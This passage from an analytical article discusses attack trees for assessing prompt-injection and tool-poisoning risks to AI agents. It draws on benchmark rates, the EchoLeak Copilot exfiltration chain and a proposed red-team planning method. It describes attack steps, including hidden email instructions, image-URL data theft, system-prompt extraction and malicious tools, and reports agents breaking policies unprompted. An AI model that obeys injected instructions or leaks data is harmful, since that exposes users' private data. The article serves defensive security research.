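Agents also broke policies in 35% of runs before the attacker did anything. An analyst who put 58.5% on the attacker's leaf would be counting violations that would have happened anyway. The attack accounts for about 23 percentage points, and the other 35 belong in a separate branch for accidents, like the one in the OpenClaw case study. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so they warn that their rates aren't probabilities for any single task. They also used a language model to judge the runs, and Nasr and colleagues found such judges unreliable.

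The attack success rate depends on what the user asks for, even with the same agent and defense. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to change an address to a stated one is fully specified, while with "do all the tasks on my to-do list," the list's contents determine what the agent does. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time on fully specified requests and 54% of the time on those that left the most to outside content.

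A company could deal with this by counting how often its users make each kind of request. Ignoring requests that fall in between, the average rate for a company where 80% are fully specified would be 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 54% = 24%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 47%. Neither company could get its figure from the paper's overall rate, which reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks.

All these differences are much larger than the sampling error. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, while overall rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

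### One step and the whole path

An attack tree needs a success rate for each step, but many tests report one rate for the whole attack. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured two steps separately for an attacker who publishes a malicious tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The agent first has to choose the tool, and the tool's reply then has to steer the agent into doing what the attacker wants.

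They developed the attacks on one model, GLM-4.6, and then tried them unchanged on four others. On GLM-4.6, agents called the malicious tool in 93.6% of tasks on average, and the full attack succeeded in 74.4%. On the other models, the averages were 63.6% and 24.5%. The rates for calling the tool include a fourth type of attack, which only runs up costs and has no success rate. Without it, the steps compare as follows:

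| Agent | Tool called | Full attack succeeded | Success once the tool was called |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.6% | 74.4% | 76% |
| Four other models | 66.1% | 24.5% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6 with a defense | 82.9% | 18.2% | 22% |

Suppose an analyst has the results for GLM-4.6 and wants to assess a different model. Measuring how often an agent calls a tool is easy, so the analyst remeasures only the first step, gets 66%, and keeps the old 76% for the second step. The tree gives 0.66 × 0.76 = 50%, about twice the true rate of 24.5%. The error is largest for GPT-5, which called the malicious tool in about 69% of tasks, but two of the three types of attack never succeeded and the third succeeded 22% of the time.

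The defense restricts what the agent may do with data from untrusted tools. It hardly affected the first step but cut the success rate of the second from 76% to 22%. A team that monitored only calls to suspicious tools would conclude that the defense had done very little. Measuring only the first step would also be misleading in the skills study. Agents running GPT-5.6 and MiniMax-M3 both read the added skills in about 83% of runs, yet policy violations rose by 11 points with GPT-5.6 and 30 with MiniMax-M3.

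A defense can also change a step it wasn't meant to affect. Zheng and colleagues built a guard that checks an agent's actions just before they run, and tested it on recruiting tasks in OpenClaw. Without the guard, 65.3% of runs broke a policy. With it, the agent tried something risky in 139 of 360 runs, and the guard stopped 115 of these, or 83%. The usual formula for a countered attack, p × (1 − q), gives 0.653 × 0.17 = 11%. The measured rate was 6.7%, because the agents attempted fewer risky actions when the guard was on, an effect that can't be predicted from its blocking rate.

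Assuming that two models fail independently can overstate how much protection one provides by checking the other. Suppose a system acts only if Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose the same action after reading the same text. In the competition, attacks worked on Opus 0.5% of the time and on Sonnet 1.0% of the time. If the models failed independently, an attack would fool both once in 20,000 attempts, which is 99% less often than it would fool Opus alone. But Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. The chance of fooling both is then at least 0.5% × 44% = 0.22%, or about once in 450 attempts, so adding Sonnet reduces the risk by about half.

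The value for a later step should be its success rate among runs in which the earlier steps succeeded, measured on the same agent with the same defenses. Measuring this is no harder than measuring each step alone, since researchers only have to record how far each attack got.

### What an attack costs the attacker

Few studies of agents publish the attacker's costs in money, but Li and colleagues do. They spent $1,186 on model usage to develop malicious tools for 380 combinations of task and attack type, or $3.12 per combination.

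Prize money gives another rough estimate of the cost per successful attack. The 2025 competition paid out of a pool of $171,800 and produced about 62,000 successful attacks, or $2.77 per success. The later competition had $40,000 in prizes and 8,648 successes, or $4.63 each. Prizes aren't wages, and some participants may have worked mostly for fun or reputation. The averages also combine targets that differ widely in difficulty. A success against Claude Opus 4.5 took 200 attempts on average (a 0.5% success rate), compared with 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

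Under the profit test, a malicious tool that costs $3.12 and works on 24.5% of tasks breaks even if each success gains the attacker $3.12 ÷ 0.245, or about $13, assuming no penalties. Almost any stolen password or payment would be worth more than that.

The $3.12 doesn't include the attacker's time, the cost of getting people to install the tool, or the work of turning stolen data into money. But the attacker can reuse a tool. When Li and colleagues developed tools on ten tasks and tried them on 50 similar ones, agents still called them 74% to 90% of the time. Development is therefore a shared step, and a tree that includes its full cost in every branch will overstate the attack's cost.

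Estimates of the number of queries an attack needs go out of date quickly because attackers' models improve. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, Kurakin and colleagues broke 27% of scenarios within 150 tries. With the newer Gemini 4 Argon attacking the same target, they broke 66% within 150 tries, so an analyst who kept the older value on the leaf would overstate how many queries an attacker needs. Upgrading the target as well brought the rate down to 13%. A query count on a leaf should therefore carry a date and the names of both models.

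### What an attack costs the victim

Damage is easiest to measure when the attack's only aim is to run up a bill. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which a malicious tool returns far more text than the task needs and encourages the agent to keep going. Many agents keep every result in their context, so the model's provider charges for the same text again at each later call.

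The bill grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If each result adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the second call processes 1,000 extra tokens, the third 2,000, and so on. The bill includes 45,000 extra tokens after ten calls and 190,000 after 20, more than four times as many.

| Sessions | Number with a listed price | Mean cost | Highest cost |
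|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |
| Under attack | 69 | $0.82 | $3.40 |

A mean of $0.82 is nearly 60 times the ordinary cost but still small for a single session. A company that ran 10,000 such sessions a month would lose about $8,000. The effect of the same attack can also vary widely between runs. In 11 runs of one attack on one model, the standard deviation of the amplification was about three times the mean, so an average from a few runs could be far off.

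The study also measures how much legitimate work a defense prevents. A limit of $0.10 per session would have cut off 51 of the 69 attacks. But in a separate test on 24 long, legitimate tasks, agents finished only 13 under that limit. When the software released more money each time it could verify progress, they finished 22. A tree with separate costs for the attacker and the defender needs figures like these, although somebody still has to decide what an unfinished task is worth.

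For other kinds of harm, the tests measure whether an attack worked but not what it would cost the victim. Stealing a test file of invented customers causes no loss. The value of real customer records depends on the business, its contracts and the law, so that figure has to come from the company or from records of past breaches.

### How often anyone attacks

No benchmark can show how often real attackers will try, because the researchers decide how many attacks to run. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. They call the rates an upper bound because participants knew more about the agent than most attackers would. A more skilled or persistent attacker with the same information could still exceed them.

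The missing frequency can matter as much as everything the tests measure. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 texts from outside the company every day, and each malicious text works 0.5% of the time:

| Share of texts that are malicious | Success rate per malicious text | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 18 |

The first row means one successful attack every five or six years, and the second means one every three weeks. The third row has as few attackers as the first, but they have perfected their attacks in advance. A company could test whether 0.5% or 50% is closer to the truth for its agent, but those tests wouldn't show whether one text in 100 or one in 10,000 is malicious.

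Google's scan of the web found that malicious injections were becoming more common, but a count of web pages doesn't show how many injections a particular agent will read. Logs from the company running the agent are a better source because they can show how many injections arrived last month, provided that the company's filters recognized them.

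## Using a tree to plan red-team tests

A red team has to decide what to attack before it can measure a success rate. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI testing focuses on flaws in individual models and overlooks the systems around them. An attack tree covers more of the system, so it could help a team choose its tests and interpret each result. There are published proposals for using trees this way with agents, but there is little evidence that a team finds more attacks with a tree than without one.

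### From scenarios to tests

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), by the security architect Christian Schneider (not Schneier, who wrote about the safe), gives the most detailed proposal. It divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages to other agents. The analyst lists the ways outside content can enter each zone, then follows a realistic attack from zone to zone, asking at each step what could go wrong and which control would stop it. The analyst then draws trees for only the highest-risk scenarios.

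Schneider's follow-up, *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (2026), turns the tree into a test plan. The tester gets direct access to a single control and attacks only that. To test a filter, for example, the tester sends text straight to the filter instead of emailing the company and waiting for the agent to read it. The best controls to test are those shared by several attack paths, those that are the only barrier on a path, and those that work only some of the time.

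Schneider's example is an assistant that summarizes emails. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions to forward sensitive attachments:

| Step in the attack | Control | Schneider's reason for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions get through email intake | Scan for text that looks like instructions | Not selected |
| The assistant retrieves the email | Labels for where text came from and how far to trust it | Several kinds of attack pass through this point |
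| The agent adopts the attacker's goal | Check that the agent is keeping to its task | Works only some of the time |
| The agent opens files | Limit on which tools each task can use | Not selected |
| The agent sends the data out | List of approved destinations, and human approval | Two controls that are meant to back each other up |

Suppose the check on the agent's task misses 15% of attacks in testing, and the approval screen shows only that the agent is trying to send an email, not why. Schneider concludes that the path is open, because the approved list and an uninformative screen probably can't make up for the attacks the check misses.

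This conclusion leaves out the limit on tools, which wasn't on the list but was probably the most useful thing to test. The steps form an AND node, so if an assistant that is summarizing emails can't open files, this path is closed no matter how weak the other controls are. Restrictions of this kind also held up better than filters against Ma and colleagues' automated attacks.

### Carrying the results up the tree

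Results from controls that work only some of the time are harder to combine. In a 2026 conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, Schneider supposes that a filter blocks 85% of injections and a check on the agent's goal blocks 70%. If the two fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attacks get past both, which is within the 5% limit that Schneider says a company might set for high-impact paths. But if the wording that gets past the filter also gets past the check, up to 15% get through.

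Schneider warns against multiplying the rates for this reason, and recommends testing whether the second control catches what the first one misses.

Schneider considers 30 to 50 attempts enough for a rough estimate at a minor leaf, but recommends calculating the sample size for important leaves. Even if 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so this result can't establish that a control keeps the rate at or below 5%.

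A direct test also starts as if the attacker had already reached the control. It doesn't show whether an attacker could get that far, or how memory, timing and the order of tool calls affect the rest of the attack. Schneider therefore recommends testing the highest-risk paths from start to finish as well.

All the rates in these examples are hypothetical. The proposed method is sensible, but it has no published results yet. Schneider, who sells workshops on it, doesn't report how many flaws it has found or how it compares with other ways of planning tests.

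### Graphs that software builds

A person has to draw Schneider's trees and redraw them whenever the agent gets a new tool. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work for multi-agent applications, though it produces an attack graph instead of a tree.

An attack tree works down from one goal, while ATAG's graph works forward from facts about the system to everything an attacker could reach. In the graph, one result can lead to several later steps and more than one final goal, whereas a strict tree would have to repeat the shared part. The logic is otherwise similar, because a rule applies only if all its conditions hold, like an AND node, and any applicable rule is enough to produce a result, like an OR node. The boundary between attack trees and attack graphs isn't sharp, since trees with shared steps are already graphs, and Gandhi and colleagues count attack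 trees as one type of attack graph.

ATAG needs three kinds of information:

- A description of the application, including which agents read users' requests, how agents pass data to each other, what tools and outside services they use, and which protections are missing.
- A list of known weaknesses in the language models. The researchers built a database of 44 records from three papers and their own attacks, with success rates where available.
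- Rules for how attacks proceed. One rule, for instance, makes an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads users' requests, its model has a known weakness, and nothing cleans the input.

A program called MulVAL then works out which attacks follow from the facts and rules.

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two working applications. One is a trip planner in which one agent reads the request, a second researches the destination online, and a third writes the itinerary. The attacker adds a malicious website to the request as a recommended source, and the itinerary sends the traveler somewhere dangerous. The other answers email automatically. The attacker's first email gets it to reveal its internal instructions, and a second gets it to reply with details of confidential messages.

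The researchers carried out these attacks, and the graphs contained every step. They present this as validation of ATAG, but they had written the rules for these particular attacks, so the graphs were almost certain to include those steps. They didn't use a graph to predict a new path and then try it on the application, and they don't report how often either complete attack succeeded. The case studies show that ATAG can describe a known attack, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

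The rules can also leave attacks out of the graph. In the trip planner, the agent that browses the web counts as vulnerable only if the attacker has already compromised the agent before it. If the developer sanitizes users' requests, every attack disappears from the graph. But the browsing agent still reads the open web and could find the malicious site through an ordinary search. A red team that planned its tests from the graph would miss that attack.

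ATAG also ranks paths by multiplying success rates, which underestimates an attack's chance of success when several results depend on the same earlier step. In the email application, the rule for data theft depends on three earlier results, all of which depend on prompt injection. Suppose an injection works half the time and every later step always works. The attack uses two emails, so it should succeed about 25% of the time if the two injections are independent, or 50% if one weakness decides both. Multiplying through ATAG's rules counts the injection four times and gives (½)⁴, or about 6%.

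A newer system, *AgentLens* (2026), comes closer to what a red team needs. It builds a graph of an agent's components, looks for paths from an outside entry point to a dangerous operation, and generates attacks to test them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a graph to trace attacks from earlier research that were reproduced in OpenClaw. That could help explain an incident, but like ATAG's case studies, it starts from known attacks.

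### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

We can check these ideas against a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed that an attacker could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, gave it a CVSS score of 9.3 and fixed it without customers needing to act.

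Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. In general terms, the attack had to combine these steps:

1. The email gets past the filter for injected instructions.
2. Copilot retrieves the email while answering an employee's question.
3. The instructions make the model select sensitive data.
4. Copilot's answer includes an outside address containing the data, which gets past the control that removes such links.
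5. The employee's browser loads the address automatically, as an image.
6. An approved Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker, which gets around the browser's list of allowed sites.

Thorough tests of each component alone could have found the weaknesses in this path's filter, link removal and list of allowed sites. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, and a control that fails to remove some outside links is faulty on its own. Schneider therefore goes too far when he argues that every component would have passed a typical review and that nothing was broken in the usual sense.

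But testing each step separately wouldn't have shown how serious these weaknesses were together. Copilot is supposed to retrieve relevant emails, so a test of that step would have passed. Filters are expected to miss some injections, and a missed link does little harm unless an attacker can control where it leads and what it contains. Somebody had to connect the steps to see that an attacker could steal an employee's data with one email.

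The discoverers connected them by trying to improve their own attack. Their first version required the employee to click a link. The second loaded an image automatically, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The final version needed no unusual action from the employee. In a tree, these would be three options under one OR node. A team that marked the node as tested after the first version would have recorded a much less serious flaw.

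Schneider recommends a simpler check, which is to ask whether an agent's session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had the first two by design, so its security depended on blocking the third. The check wouldn't have found the particular weaknesses, but it would have given testers a good reason to concentrate on how data could leave.

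It is unclear whether a tree drawn before the discovery would have included this attack. Schneider's published trees came afterwards, and one has a leaf for data that leaves through an approved site, so other teams can now test for it. The MATRA tree for OpenClaw also includes theft through an image address.

### Do testers find more with a tree?

No published experiment seems to have compared red teams with and without an attack tree, on agents or on ordinary software, though a few studies come close. Some automated attack programs have similar names, such as Tree of Attacks, which searches through different attempts to get a model to break its rules, not through the steps of an attack on a system.

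In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) had language models attack ten practice computers, which involved 103 steps in total. In one condition, the model chose its next action from a fixed tree of 30 known techniques. In the other, it wrote and updated its own tree, so neither condition was completely unguided.

| Model | Steps completed, fixed tree | Steps completed, model's own tree | Extra queries with its own tree |
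|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 13.5% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.8% | 16.5% | 119% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% | 206% |

The fixed tree greatly helped the two weaker models, which otherwise tended to repeat steps without making progress. With the tree, GPT-4 completed only three more of the 103 steps and the same number of computers, five, but it needed far fewer queries. All three models are now old, and current ones probably need less of this help. Nakano and colleagues concede that the fixed tree rules out any technique that isn't on it. They expect less constrained agents to do better eventually, as models improve at planning.

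Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, found a similar pattern with a program that attacks practice websites. The program records what it learns in a graph, which it can use to suggest what to try next. These suggestions didn't change which tasks it could solve, but on the tasks it did solve, they reduced the average number of rounds by about 33% for medium tasks and 48% for hard ones.

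The closest evidence for human testers is a study of a medical records system. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared planned tests, which testers wrote from an industry checklist, with exploratory tests, in which testers followed their own knowledge and ideas.

| | Planned tests | Exploratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 37 | 185 |
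| Flaws found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |
| Categories of flaw covered, out of ten | 9 | 7 |

Exploratory testing found about three times as many flaws per hour as planned testing, but the planned tests covered more kinds of flaw. Each approach also found flaws that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both. The hourly rates come from student teams working on one system, and the planned tests followed a checklist rather than a tree. The study also counted individual flaws, whereas the main reason to draw a tree is to find attacks that combine several steps.

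### Untested branches and missing ones

A tree may be useful even if it doesn't help testers find more flaws because, unlike a list of 185 flaws, it can show where nobody looked. Schneider suggests labeling each node by its evidence: untested, reviewed on paper, tested separately, tested as part of a full attack, or tested across several versions of the system. A manager could then see that a team had attacked the email filter many times but had never tried the payment tool.

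The tree can also record why a control exists. For example, an attacker might get a harmless tool approved and later add malicious instructions to its description. A company can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of the description and checking it each time the agent uses the tool. As of July 2026, this check is optional under AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, so a company that keeps only the mandatory controls might remove it. If the tree includes the check, the company can see which attack would become possible again without it, and which attacks it doesn't cover, such as changing what a tool does while keeping its description the same.

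A team can test every branch of a tree and still miss an attack that nobody drew. One of Schneider's trees, which he simplified for publication, covers a malicious tool server that steals a developer's credentials. Its root is an AND node with four children: the developer installs the server, its instructions reach the agent, the server can access the credentials, and the agent can contact the attacker. According to this tree, blocking the agent's outside connections prevents the theft. But a server that can already read the credentials might send them to the attacker over its own connection, which testing the agent's connections wouldn't reveal.

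An attack path can still succeed when every control along it passes its own test. For example, a filter might correctly let a harmless-looking note into the agent's memory, and a later check might correctly accept an instruction from that memory. Both controls do what their tests require, but the note can still redirect the agent in a later session.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining automated attacks with human experts, who look for the multi-step attacks that automated tools miss. It also recommends recording every tool call and memory change during the tests, and turning each successful attack into a test that the system must pass before every release. A team with a tree could also add a branch for each new attack. The team would have to repeat old tests after changing the model, tools or prompts, because the change may stop a control from working.
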